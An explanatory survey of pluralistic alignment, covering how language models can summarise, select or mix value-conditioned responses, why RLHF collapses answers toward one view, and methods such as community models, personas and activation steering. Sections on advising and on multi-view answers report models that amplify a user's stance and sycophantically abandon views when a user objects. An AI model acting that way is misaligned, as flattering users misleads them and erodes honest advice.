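# Combining Value-Conditioned Responses in Pluralistic Alignment: One Answer or a Population Distribution

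## The three ways to combine responses

Alignment research tries to make large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, act in accordance with human intentions and values. Pluralistic alignment is the branch that addresses differences in people's values, which leave many questions without a single answer that suits everyone. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) proposed three things a model might do with such questions: present all the reasonable views, answer from whichever view the user names, or give each answer as often as a stated population would. Several later systems pursue these aims by producing a handful of responses to a question, each from a different point of view, and then summarising them, selecting one, or mixing the answers in set proportions.

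Suppose a school asks a chatbot whether to require vaccination for its pupils. Of the parents, 50% would choose A (require it), 30% B (require it with exemptions) and 20% C (no requirement). A chatbot that always answers A agrees with half the parents and never mentions what the other half think.

### Why training on averaged preferences can give one answer

Developers shape most chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which contractors first wrote example answers for the model to imitate, then compared answers the model produced. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict which answer the contractors would prefer, and the developers adjusted the language model so that its answers earned high scores from the reward model.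 Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors and cautioned that the result reflected the preferences of that group and of the researchers, not a broader notion of human values. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats RLHF as one component of post-training, the set of methods that turn a raw text predictor into a useful assistant.

The reward model gives each answer a single score and receives no information about who rated it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the example of a hypothetical chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers about topics other than the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who need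 it.

The answer with the highest score may not even be the most popular one. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, given enough comparisons, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, the average rate at which an answer beats each of the others. Suppose the parents who choose A or C all put B second, and the parents who choose B put A last. A then wins half of its comparisons with each of the others, so its Borda count is 50%. B wins 50% against A and 80% against C, so its Borda count is 65%. The reward model would favour B, which only 30% of parents would choose.

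The last stage of training then widens whatever lead the winner has. This stage includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, and a number β sets the strength of the penalty. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out where the training would end up if it reached its optimum. If a share p of raters prefers answer y to its rival, the trained model gives y with probability

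π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p^(1/β),

where π_ref(y) is the probability of y under the starting model and ∝ means "in proportion to". Developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' shares to somewhere between the 10th and the 100th power. At β = 0.1, and with a starting model that leans neither way, an 80/20 split among raters becomes 99.9999% against 0.0001%.

The formula extends to more than two answers, provided that one score per answer can reproduce the raters' choices. If so, and β is again 0.1, a 50/30/20 split among parents produces a model that answers A 99.4% of the time, B 0.6% of the time and C about once in ten thousand. With the second choices described above, which no single set of scores fits exactly, the model would instead answer B about 98% of the time, so the school would still get the same answer almost every time.

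Real training runs do not reach this optimum, but experiments show the same tendency. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained copies of Llama-3.1, an openly available model, on everyday dilemmas between two cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They simulated disagreement among raters by reversing the preferred answer on a random share of the training questions. With a 75/25 split and the strongest optimisation, the model favoured the majority's side on 93% of new questions. The figure was 92% with unanimous raters, so the dissenting quarter had no visible effect. Even a 55/45 split produced 70%. These percentages do not transfer directly to commercial chatbots, because each run trained the model on a single value, whereas chatbot developers mix many objectives. Sorensen and colleagues had earlier compared LLaMA, Gemma and GPT-3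 models before and after alignment training. With one exception, the aligned versions' answers to survey and personality questions were further from those of real populations.

Some trained models, however, give different users different verdicts. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan and Fore (2026) asked six models contested questions. On public policy, three adopted and amplified the user's initial position, one overrode it, and two declined to reach a verdict. A model that echoes its users gives different people different answers, but it is a poor remedy for the problem because each person hears only a stronger version of their own opinion.

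### The three aims

Sorensen and colleagues begin by separating correct answers from reasonable ones. A correct answer is one that somebody can conclusively verify, or one that the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with. A reasonable answer is one with "suggestive, but inconclusive, evidence" behind it, or one with which "significant swaths of the population would agree". Developers may add restrictions from above, for instance on grounds of safety. If R is the set of all pairs of a question and a reasonable answer to it, and Y is the set of possible answers, then the Overton window of a question x is

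W(x) = {y ∈ Y | (x, y) ∈ R},

or in words, all the reasonable answers to x. The name comes from political science, where it means the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time.

A model M is *Overton-pluralistic* if M(x) = W(x), meaning that its output contains every reasonable answer and no unreasonable one. A single text can meet this condition by presenting all the answers in the set. In the school example, a reply that sets out A, B and C would meet it, assuming that all three count as reasonable.

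A model M is *steerably pluralistic* with respect to a set of attributes if, for a question x and any attribute a in the set, the response M(x, a) faithfully reflects a. An attribute can be a value, a school of thought or a group of people with a shared culture. A response faithfully reflects an attribute if it is consistent with the attribute or follows from it. For example, a parent who asks for an answer that puts family choice first should get one that does.

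A model is *distributionally pluralistic* with respect to a reference population G if it is as likely to give the answer y as that population is. Shetty, Naseem and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs*, write this as

P_M(y | x) = P_G(y | x).

If G is the parents of the school, the model should answer A in 50% of runs, B in 30% and C in 20%.

A model can meet one of these aims without meeting another. If it answers A, B and C in exactly the parents' proportions, each user still sees only one view. If it sets out all three views in every reply, it covers the window but does not reproduce how often parents choose each answer. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, make the same point using the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. One can check whether a reply covers the defensible positions, whether it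 follows a condition such as access for people with limited mobility, or whether the model's answers match the shares in a population, but passing one of these checks is no evidence of passing another.

The definition of "reasonable" matters a lot here, and papers do not all use the word in the same way. Shetty and colleagues describe a reasonable answer as one that the majority of the population would agree upon, which is much stricter than "significant swaths". If each parent backs exactly one answer, at most one answer can have a majority, so the window contains one answer or none. (Even A, at exactly 50%, would fall just short.) Under the stricter definition, several answers can be reasonable only if people can accept more than one.

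In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. They give the date of Malaysia's independence as an example of a question with more than one acceptable answer. Depending on the historical frame, it can be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. On 85 of 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more of the three judges, so picking a single winner would have discarded an answer that most judges accepted.

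The study shows that a rule with one winner discards answers people find acceptable, but that percentage alone doesn't show that the discarded answers express distinct values. The judges accepted 65% of all the responses they saw, and at that rate about 80% of prompts would have two accepted responses even if the acceptances had fallen at random. Chua and colleagues rely on the judges' written reasons as evidence that the values are distinct.

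### From several responses to one output

Training can also damage a model's ability to give another view when asked. When Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1 toward one side of a value conflict, the share of multiple-choice questions on which it would follow instructions to take either side fell from 88% to 0.9%. The loss was smaller when the model wrote freely. Its score when told to argue for the side that training had opposed fell from 6.28 to 5.12 on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral and 7 is full compliance. So a single model may still be able to express a view that its training opposed, but less reliably than before.

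Systems with the common design produce each view separately. A *value-conditioned response* is one that a model produces when conditioned on a stated value, perspective, persona or community. *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term, and its system pushes a model's internal activity toward one value at a time. Other systems prompt a model to play a persona, or train a small model on one community's writings.

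*Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) took the last of these routes and set out the pipeline that later work follows. It starts with k community models c₁, …, cₖ, each a small language model fine-tuned on the texts of one community. The researchers used six by default, trained on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media. Given a question x, each community model writes a comment, mᵢ = cᵢ(x). A larger combining model L, which other papers call the main or aggregator model, then reads the comments and produces the final output. L can be a commercial model whose internals the researchers cannot access, although mixing requires access to the probabilities it assigns to answers.

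For the school's question, let k be 3 and let the value-conditioned responses run as follows:

- m₁, from protecting others: require vaccination, because an unvaccinated pupil puts classmates at risk, including those who cannot have the vaccine themselves.
- m₂, from personal autonomy: set no requirement, because medical decisions about a child belong to the family.
- m₃, from care for special cases: require vaccination, but exempt pupils who have a medical reason and hear other requests one by one.

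**Summarise.** To serve the Overton aim, the combining model receives the question along with all the responses and writes one text:

y = L(x | m₁, …, mₖ).

The school would read something like this: "Some people would require vaccination for every pupil, since the unvaccinated put others at risk. Others would let families decide. A third group would require it but allow exemptions, especially medical ones." The text includes all three answers without recommending one or indicating that more than twice as many parents support A as C.

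**Select.** To serve the steerable aim, the combining model picks the response that best reflects the attribute a in the user's request, and then answers with that response as its guide:

m = select(m₁, …, mₖ | L, x, a), followed by y = L(x | m, a).

If the request names personal autonomy, the combining model should pick m₂ and argue for C. If it names protecting others, the model should pick m₁ and answer A. The final text uses only the response the model picks, so a wrong pick can produce a fluent answer that reflects a value the user did not name.

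**Mix.** To serve the distributional aim, the combining model reads the responses one at a time. After each one it assigns a probability to every possible answer, which gives a distribution dᵢ = L(x | mᵢ). The system then adds these distributions together:

d = w₁d₁ + … + wₖdₖ,

where the weights w₁, …, wₖ sum to one and say how much each distribution counts. Feng and colleagues suggest population shares as weights, such as the proportions of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents in the United States. Suppose that half of the school's parents put protecting others first, a fifth put autonomy first and the remaining 30% care most about special cases. With invented probabilities for the combining model, the sum looks like this:

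| The combining model has read | Weight | A (require) | B (with exemptions) | C (no requirement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m₁, protecting others | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| m₂, personal autonomy | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| m₃, care for special cases | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Mixture | 1.0 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

For example, the entry for A is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48. The mixture of 48%, 30% and 22% is close to the parents' 50%, 30% and 20%, and far from the 99.4% for A that the RLHF formula gave. The output is a set of probabilities, without prose or reasons. A user who receives one draw from it will still see a single letter.

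All three operations depend on what the value-conditioned responses contain. Suppose some parents would accept a vaccination requirement for measles only, and none of the three responses mentions this view. Selection can then offer those parents only the closest available response. Mixing can't include their view either because, as Wu and Bodhwani point out, no choice of weights can recover a perspective missing from the components. A summary could include it, since the combining model can add views of its own, but the formula doesn't require this. *Modular Pluralism* addresses such gaps by training another community model for the missing group and plugging it in, which leaves the combining model unchanged.

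## Deciding what the answer should do and whose views count

Before producing any value-conditioned responses, the designer of a pluralistic system must decide what the output should do with disagreement and whose judgments determine whether it has succeeded. For example, a school asking about a vaccine could want a summary of parents' views, an argument from one view, or a forecast of what parents would say. It could check the result against all its parents, against the parents in one town, or only against those whose children cannot have the vaccine. A system that succeeds for one combination of output and judges can fail for another.

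### The two layers

Wu and Bodhwani organise their survey of the field around these decisions, which they call layers. The first layer is the aim: Overton, steerable or distributional. The second is the reference population, meaning the people whose judgments define success, and it comes in three classes:

- An *aggregate population* is a defined set of people that the evaluation does not divide any further, such as all the parents of the school.
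- A *country or region* is a reference only if the evaluation compares places or gives the model a place as a condition. A representative sample of one country otherwise counts as an aggregate population.
- A *subgroup* is a part of a population that shares one or more social or demographic attributes, such as mothers under 30.

One survey can supply all three references, but matching one doesn't guarantee matching another. A chatbot might match parents as a whole and still misrepresent both mothers and fathers, because errors about one group can cancel errors about the other. Checking smaller groups exposes such errors but requires more data. Suppose 1,000 people answer a survey and the designer divides them by two genders, six age bands and five religions. The 60 resulting groups average about 17 people each. If 20% of a group that size favours C, the standard error of the estimate is about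 10 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points for the full sample.

Wu and Bodhwani collected 70 works that were public by 14 October 2026 and placed 29 of them in a grid of aims and references. A paper that tests two targets appears twice, which gives 38 assignments:

| Aim | Aggregate population | Country or region | Subgroup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
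| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 | 18 |
| Total | 7 | 17 | 14 | 38 |

They warn that these counts describe only the works their search found and coded. The low Overton total is not evidence that research on that aim is less mature or less important. The zero for steerable work on aggregate populations also depends on coding conventions, since a paper can steer a model toward a school of thought without naming any people who hold it.

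The two zeros in the Overton row are more informative. They mean that no paper that met the criteria tested whether a model covers the views that a particular country or subgroup considers defensible. Parents at a religious school and parents at a secular one might well disagree about which views are defensible. Wu and Bodhwani suggest a benchmark built by asking several well-sampled groups the same contested question and recording which views each group considers defensible.

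The grid classifies reference populations but does not determine which one a system should use. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, distinguish four groups with a stake in a model: the data workers who label examples and rank outputs, the developers, the users, and the indirect stakeholders, who are affected by the model but don't use it. When a doctor uses a model to take clinical notes, for example, the patient is an indirect stakeholder. In the school's case, a survey of parents leaves out the pupils and teachers, who would also be affected by the vaccination rule. Ziems and colleagues offer no formula for choosing among indirect stakeholders, but they suggest that designers consider who has little voice in the design and who is most likely to be harmed.

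### What each aim gives up

Suppose the school tries three chatbots, each of which does one thing perfectly:

| What the chatbot does | Covers all three views in one reply | Follows a value the user names | Matches the parents' 50/30/20 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets out A, B and C in every reply, whatever the request | Yes | No | No |
| Argues from any value the user names, and otherwise answers A | No | Yes | No |
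| Draws one answer at random in the parents' proportions, whatever the request | No | No | Yes |

A single system could pass all three tests by behaving differently for different requests.

**Summaries** suit people who are still making up their minds. Sorensen and colleagues argue that a model which gives only one reasonable answer may have picked it in an idiosyncratic or biased way, whereas several differing judgments encourage the user to deliberate. One drawback is that a summary of three policies won't fit an online form with one box for the school's policy. A summary without figures also hides how common each view is, so the school's summary would read the same whether the parents split 50/30/20 or 96/2/2.

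**Selection** suits people who already have a viewpoint and want help with it, for instance in drafting a speech. It leaves out other views, so a parent who asks for the case for family choice may hear nothing about classmates who cannot have the vaccine. The designer also has to decide which values and groups a user may name. Sorensen and colleagues would consider ruling out hate speech, and they warn that broad attributes oversimplify the people they describe. A request to answer "as a religious parent" could easily produce a stereotype, since religious parents disagree with one another about vaccination.

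Distributions suit people who study populations. Sorensen and colleagues list uses such as piloting a survey or simulating a society. A distribution is much less useful to someone who wants advice. If the chatbot draws its answers in the parents' proportions, two parents who ask the same question will get different answers 62% of the time. A parent will have to ask between six and seven times, on average, to see all three answers. The target distribution is also hard to define, because a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious reference population, and for many open-ended questions nobody has collected data on how often people give each answer.

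A model that matches the population's distribution also gives harmful views as often as people hold them. Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting the output to a window of reasonable answers. Suppose the parents actually split 45/27/18 between A, B and C, and the remaining 10% want the school to publish the names of unvaccinated children. Removing that last answer and dividing the other shares by 0.9 gives 50/30/20. The school should probably want this from an adviser, but it no longer represents the parents accurately, because the chatbot never gives a view that a tenth of them hold. Wu and Bodhwani recommend that researchers say whether they are estimating a human distribution or deliberately changing it.

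### Who decides which views are reasonable

Sorensen and colleagues sketch two ways to decide which answers fall within the Overton window. The designer can ask a population an open question, cluster the answers by meaning, poll people on which clusters are reasonable, and keep those that reach a minimum level of support. Alternatively, someone can list the unreasonable answers and use an entailment model, which judges whether one text implies another, to check whether an output contains any of them. Experts or safety rules can narrow the window in either case.

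Clustering survey answers can hide people's reasons. A parent who opposes the requirement on religious grounds and a parent who distrusts the manufacturer would both answer C, and if the clustering software merges them, the summary may give only one parent's reason. The survey's wording can also exclude people. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) argues that differing answers can still share a single fixed framing. In its example, a system answers planning questions from several perspectives, all of which assume that accessibility is a stable, visible property. A wheelchair user who knows that the lift is often broken might reject that assumption. Similarly, a parent who would rather the school ran a free clinic than made any rule has no good answer to "Should we require vaccination?"

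*A minimum level of support.* The threshold matters a great deal and is hard to justify. A threshold of 25% would remove C from the school's window, while 15% would keep it. The parents of children with a rare immune disorder might be 1% of the school, which is below any plausible threshold, though they have more at stake than almost anyone. Sampling error can also exclude a view that meets the threshold. If 6% of a large population holds a view and the threshold is 5%, a random sample of 100 people will wrongly exclude it about 28% of the time. The result also depends on whether the poll asks people which answer they would choose or which answers they find defensible, since the second question lets them support several.

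*Experts.* A panel of doctors could exclude a popular claim that the evidence contradicts, which a poll can't do. Sorensen and colleagues note that expert annotation may be hard to scale. A doctor also knows more than most parents about how measles spreads, but that knowledge gives the doctor no special authority on how much family choice should count against the risk to others. Parents could accept everything the panel says about measles and still object if it removed C.

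*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that developers should settle on a non-negotiable floor of safety filters before they try to represent anyone's preferences, and should admit that this floor rules out "a vast array of actual human preferences". *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) agrees that a system should not surface or act on every preference that people express. The obvious objection is that a private company would then decide which opinions its users get to read. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* responds to this kind of worry by demanding that the process of drawing boundaries be public, respect rights and remain open to challenge.

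These objections apply to different parts of a question, so a designer can reduce them by using a different method for each part. Experts can check factual claims, polls can establish which value judgments people regard as defensible, and a short published safety filter can remove answers such as naming unvaccinated children. Small minorities would still need an exemption from the threshold, and somebody would have to decide which minorities get one. Wu and Bodhwani advise recording who proposed and who validated each view, including any disagreement over whether it was defensible, which would at least let an excluded group see where the decision went against it.

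### False balance

Journalists have long faced the charge of false balance, which means giving two sides equal prominence when the evidence strongly favours one. Sorensen and colleagues accept that a model with a poorly defined window could do the same. One can set out the objection as follows:

1. An Overton-pluralistic summary presents every view in the window.
2. The views in a window can differ greatly in popularity or in the evidence for them.
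3. If a summary gives the views similar space and says nothing about these differences, readers will conclude that the views have similar standing.
4. A model should not leave its readers with a false impression that it could have avoided.
5. Therefore, a model should not give such summaries when the views differ greatly in standing.

Premise 1 is true by definition. Premise 2 follows from the definition of a reasonable answer, under which an answer with "significant swaths" of support qualifies even without good evidence. A designer could weaken premise 2 by having experts remove false claims, but differences in popularity would remain. Few people would reject premise 4. Premise 3, which is a claim about how people read, is the most uncertain.

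Sorensen and colleagues reply that the model could present each view along with its level of support or certainty. The school would then read: "Half of our parents would require vaccination for every pupil, three in ten would allow exemptions, and one in five would have no requirement." These proportions would make it clear that the parents are not evenly divided.

But support and certainty are different quantities, and the reply works only if the model reports the relevant one. Suppose 15% of the parents believe that the measles vaccine causes autism, which large studies have found to be false. "15% of parents believe this" is accurate, but it omits that the belief is wrong and may even make it look respectable, so the model has to report what the evidence shows. However, no study could settle how much family choice should count against a risk to classmates, so a model that attached a degree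 of certainty to each side would be inventing a number. It can report how many people take each side, as long as it doesn't imply that the larger group is right.

The school can also take its figures from a survey, but most people who ask a chatbot about a contested question don't have one, and a model that guesses the shares is attempting distributional pluralism with all its difficulties. Sorensen and colleagues noted in 2024 that the models of the time struggled to express certainty. Some designers will also have good reason to leave the shares out. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a tool for deliberation may emphasise neglected arguments on purpose, and a "20%" label might encourage people to skip the argument beneath it.

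The reply therefore defeats the objection where a good survey or a clear body of evidence exists, which includes many of the cases that worry people most, such as settled science. Where neither exists, the model can still tell the user that it is unknown how common or well supported each view is. That is less informative than a number, but premise 3 depends on the answer not mentioning the matter at all.

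### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company intends its models to behave. The current version, announced on 29 October 2026 in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, rests on five values: staying faithful to what people intend, keeping harm to a minimum, being honest and transparent, supporting human agency, and acting with care. Honesty and human agency bear directly on contested questions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

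In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a new passage saying that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides "what future society should choose". An earlier version had more specific rules, two of which Mowshowitz lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*: to assume an objective point of view, and to present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. Both were user-level rules, which users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and judged them "philosophically and practically similar", so the general approach to contested questions has probably survived the change in wording. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases.

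OpenAI is reluctant to have its models choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society. In March 2026 it wrote that this would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI was writing about instructions rather than opinions, but the same reasoning counts against a model that gives every user one verdict on a disputed moral question.

Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, as it stood in May 2026), asks the company's model, Claude, to offer balanced perspectives where relevant, be wary of promoting its own views, and respect users' right to reach their own conclusions. The reason it gives is that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them all in one direction could affect society far more than one person doing the same, and could lead to "a homogenization of views".

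But Askell and Carlsmith do not want Claude to use balance to avoid hard questions. They call it "epistemic cowardice" and a violation of honesty to give deliberately vague or noncommittal answers to avoid controversy or placate people. They also count selective emphasis that creates a false impression as deception. Under these rules, Claude should not answer a question about vaccines and autism with a list of perspectives. The constitution still allows Claude to write a persuasive essay for a view it doesn't hold, because both Claude and the user understand that the essay is not a sincere statement of Claude's opinion.

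On political questions, Anthropic wants Claude to avoid unsolicited opinions, keep to the facts, try to represent multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. When Claude makes that case, people who hold the view should recognise and support its description.

Anthropic asks for something close to Overton pluralism by default on political questions without a consensus, and for steerable pluralism when a user requests one side. OpenAI's earlier rules are similar. None of these rules requires a model to give answers in the proportions of a population, which makes sense for products whose users mostly want help with their own questions. But someone, or some model, still has to judge whether a question lacks a consensus and which perspectives deserve a place in the answer, which is the hardest part of the Overton aim.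 Written policies also describe only intended behaviour, and Askell and Carlsmith warn that Claude's behaviour may not always match Anthropic's.

### How multi-view answers affect readers

The case for summaries rests on the claim that they help people think, and the false-balance objection rests on the claim that they can mislead. The evidence for both claims is mostly indirect. Sorensen and colleagues cite Krügel and colleagues (2023) and Jakesch and colleagues (2023) for the claim that inconsistent or opinionated advice from language models affects users' judgments. That is a reason to worry about one-sided answers, but it doesn't show that presenting several sides works better. Sorensen and colleagues also cite research on human deliberation, including Landemore and Page (2015), for the benefits of exposure to diverse ideas. However, someone reading a chatbot's summary can stop at the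 paragraph they already agree with, without being questioned as they could be in a discussion.

To test this, researchers could randomly assign people to read a one-sided answer, a plain summary of three views, or the same summary with figures showing how many people hold each view. They could then ask readers how common each view is, how good the evidence is, and what they themselves think. If readers of the plain summary overestimated how common the rarest view is and the figures corrected the error, premise 3 of the false-balance objection and the reply to it would both be right.

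A study of single replies would still leave out the rest of the conversation. Wu and Bodhwani argue that comparing a model's fixed responses with survey data cannot show whether users can discover alternative views, steer the system predictably or correct its mistaken assumptions about them. They recommend interaction studies, citing *A Roadmap to Impactful Pluralistic Alignment Research* by Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2026).

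*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that RLHF makes models inclined to agree with whoever they are talking to, so a system can look pluralistic across a population and still fail in an individual conversation. It reports signs of this failure in two leading models when prompts put them under pressure. For example, a chatbot might give a parent a fair summary of all three vaccination policies but, after the parent objects to one, argue only for the other two. An evaluation that scored only the first reply would count this conversation as a success.

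## Producing the value-conditioned responses

Once a designer has chosen an aim and a reference population, the system needs responses that express different views. Researchers have mainly produced these by training a small model on each community's writing, asking a model to play several characters, or altering a model's internal activity while it writes. The methods differ in the resources they use and in what must be done to add a new view. With any of them, a response may not match what the people it represents would say.

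### Community models

*Modular Pluralism* makes its six community models from copies of Mistral-7B, an openly available language model. Each copy was trained to predict the next word in its own collection of political news or social media posts, so nobody had to write down the community's values. If the school asks about its vaccination rule, the copy trained on right-leaning posts should comment roughly as the people who wrote those posts would.

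Real people wrote these texts, which may contain arguments that no designer would have thought to list. But people who post about politics are not a random sample of those who share their political views. Some communities also write too little to train a model on, which is probably true of parents of children with a rare immune disorder.

The choice of texts also affects whose opinions the system matches. The six collections came mostly from American outlets and forums, and the system's gains in matching national opinion were largest for the United States (25.8%) and smallest for Nigeria (9.3%). The researchers trained one more model per continent on CultureBank, a collection of texts about cultural norms, to cover more cultures.

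They first added a single continental model to the original six. They compared the output with national surveys using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. The Asian model reduced the distance for Japan and India by 5.2% on average, and the African model reduced it for Nigeria and Kenya by 6.7%, while the match for unrelated countries stayed about as good. These gains are small. A distance of 0.300, for example, would fall to about 0.284 or 0.280. This may be partly because a single Asian model has to represent both Japan and India.

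The researchers also replaced the political models with the continental ones, and then tried both kinds together. With ChatGPT as the combining model, the scores were:

| Task | Better score | Political models | Cultural models | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering the values relevant to a situation | Higher | 0.290 | 0.258 | 0.378 |
| Following a named value | Higher | 0.730 | 0.605 | 0.783 |
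| Answering US opinion questions as a named group | Lower | 0.346 | 0.475 | 0.470 |
| Matching target distributions on moral dilemmas | Lower | 0.153 | 0.140 | 0.136 |
| Matching national opinion surveys | Lower | 0.316 | 0.322 | 0.300 |

Using the cultural and political models together gave the best score on four of the five tasks, although some of that gain may come from having more comments, if the combined pool was larger. The cultural models alone matched national surveys slightly less well than the political ones did, perhaps because texts about a region's customs reveal little about its residents' views on policy.

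The researchers report that both pools that included cultural models did worse on the US opinion questions, and they attribute this to the survey's American focus. That conclusion depends on the column's label, which marks lower scores as better. Elsewhere they measure the same task by accuracy, where higher is better, so if these figures are also accuracies, the cultural models helped.

### Personas

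*Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) replaced the community models with personas that a model invents for each question. Later papers call this system Ethos. It first asks the model DeepSeek-R1 for six personas with contrasting ethical perspectives on the situation. DeepSeek-R1 gives each persona a name, a core value, an ethical framework, a right or duty, an emotion and a stakeholder role. For example, the Public Health Steward is a utilitarian who values collective wellbeing and speaks for public health systems. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, then writes a moral comment of about 180 words as each persona in turn.

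This method needs no corpus, and the personas can fit the question. For the school, they might include a nurse, a libertarian parent and a pupil who cannot have the vaccine. Excluding the time DeepSeek-R1 takes to generate the personas, the method is about as fast as using community models. Six comments took 6.01 seconds on average, compared with 6.11 seconds for six community models.

Zhong and colleagues measured how much each part of the design contributes to coverage, the share of the reference values that the final answer expresses. One persona gave 38.0%, two gave 40.4%, three gave 43.7% and six gave 44.3%, so the last three personas added less than one point. The description of each persona mattered more. With only a name and a core value for each, six personas reached 36.8%. Adding a right or duty did not improve coverage, but adding an ethical framework as well raised it to 42.7%.

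Adding more personas helped only a little, which suggests that they overlap, and the paper's analysis of a failure supports this. In the situation "Refusing to share junk food with a morbidly obese person", at least three of the personas based their arguments on health, while another spoke as a "Food Owner", a role that hardly corresponds to any real group of people.

### Activation steering

VISPA, a system built by Zheng and colleagues, intervenes inside the language model using a technique called activation steering. Each layer of the model represents every word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Adding a suitable list of numbers to the hidden states can shift the model's output toward a chosen property, such as a positive tone. This requires access to the model's internals, so the researchers steered two open models, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B.

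The system starts from a pool of 31 values:

| Origin | Values |
|---|---|
| Schwartz's theory of basic human values | Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence, universalism |
| Dimensions for comparing national cultures | Power distance, uncertainty avoidance, individualism, masculinity, long-term orientation, indulgence |
| Moral theories | Commonsense morality, deontology, utilitarianism, justice, virtue ethics, ubuntu, Confucianism |
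| AI safety | Fairness, truthfulness, toxicity, harmfulness |
| Values from outside Western moral traditions | Face, karma, honor, spirituality |

Toxicity is an odd item on this list because few people hold it as a value. In a published example about eating a mango with dirty hands, the comment steered toward toxicity praises the act and ignores hygiene.

**Choosing the values.** An entailment model gives each value V a relevance score g(x, V) for the question x. VISPA keeps the six highest-scoring values, to match the number of comments in the earlier systems. One test situation was destroying an oil rig to save 100 babies from dying of cancer. The top six values were benevolence (0.94), justice (0.91), virtue ethics (0.89), harmfulness (0.86), utilitarianism (0.85) and achievement (0.85). Its reference values were protection of life, environmental protection, property rights and the rule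 of law. Benevolence plausibly covers protection of life, and justice plausibly covers the rule of law, but none of the six clearly covers the other two.

**Steering the model.** For each selected value, VISPA changes the hidden states in layers 10 to 25 by

ĥ = h + λv,

where h is the original hidden state, v is a direction that represents the value and λ is the strength of the push. To find v, the researchers generated pairs of texts about the same scenario, one expressing the value and the other opposing it. Because the scenario stays the same, the difference between the hidden states should mostly reflect the value. They tried three ways of turning these pairs into v and λ:

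- *Projection* subtracts the opposing text's hidden state from the supporting text's in each pair. It then takes the first principal component of these differences, which is the direction along which they vary most. λ is always 1.
- *Averaging* subtracts the mean hidden state of the opposing texts from that of the supporting texts. λ is a fixed number for each value, with 0.5 as the default for values that have no published setting.
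- *Probe calibration* trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell supporting hidden states from opposing ones. λ is the smallest push that makes the probe confident enough that the value is present.

The third method adapts λ to each input, and a little algebra shows how. The probe's confidence is P(h) = σ(w·h + b), where w and b are learned numbers and σ turns any number into a probability. The direction v is w divided by its length ‖w‖, so adding λv raises w·h + b by λ‖w‖. To reach a confidence threshold P₀, the smallest push is therefore

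λ = max(0, [ln(P₀ / (1 − P₀)) − (w·h + b)] / ‖w‖).

Suppose P₀ is 0.9, ‖w‖ is 2, and the probe gives the unsteered text a probability of 0.2. The push is (2.20 + 1.39) / 2, or about 1.8. If the probability were already 0.95, the push would be zero.

Zheng and colleagues use probe calibration by default, although no method was best on every measure. Probe calibration produced the least gibberish (0.7%, against 6.8% for projection and 11.9% for averaging) but the most repetition (17.3%, against 0.3% for projection). When they steered LLaMA3-8B, projection gave higher coverage than probe calibration with six of the seven combining models. Probe calibration came closer to national survey answers with six of the seven.

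VISPA runs the model once per value, because combining several directions in a single run makes the output unstable and dilutes each value. For example, if the directions for self-direction and conformity are roughly opposite, adding both would cancel much of each one's effect, and the comment on the school's rule might express neither value. Separate runs produce one comment that favors family choice and another that favors following shared rules.

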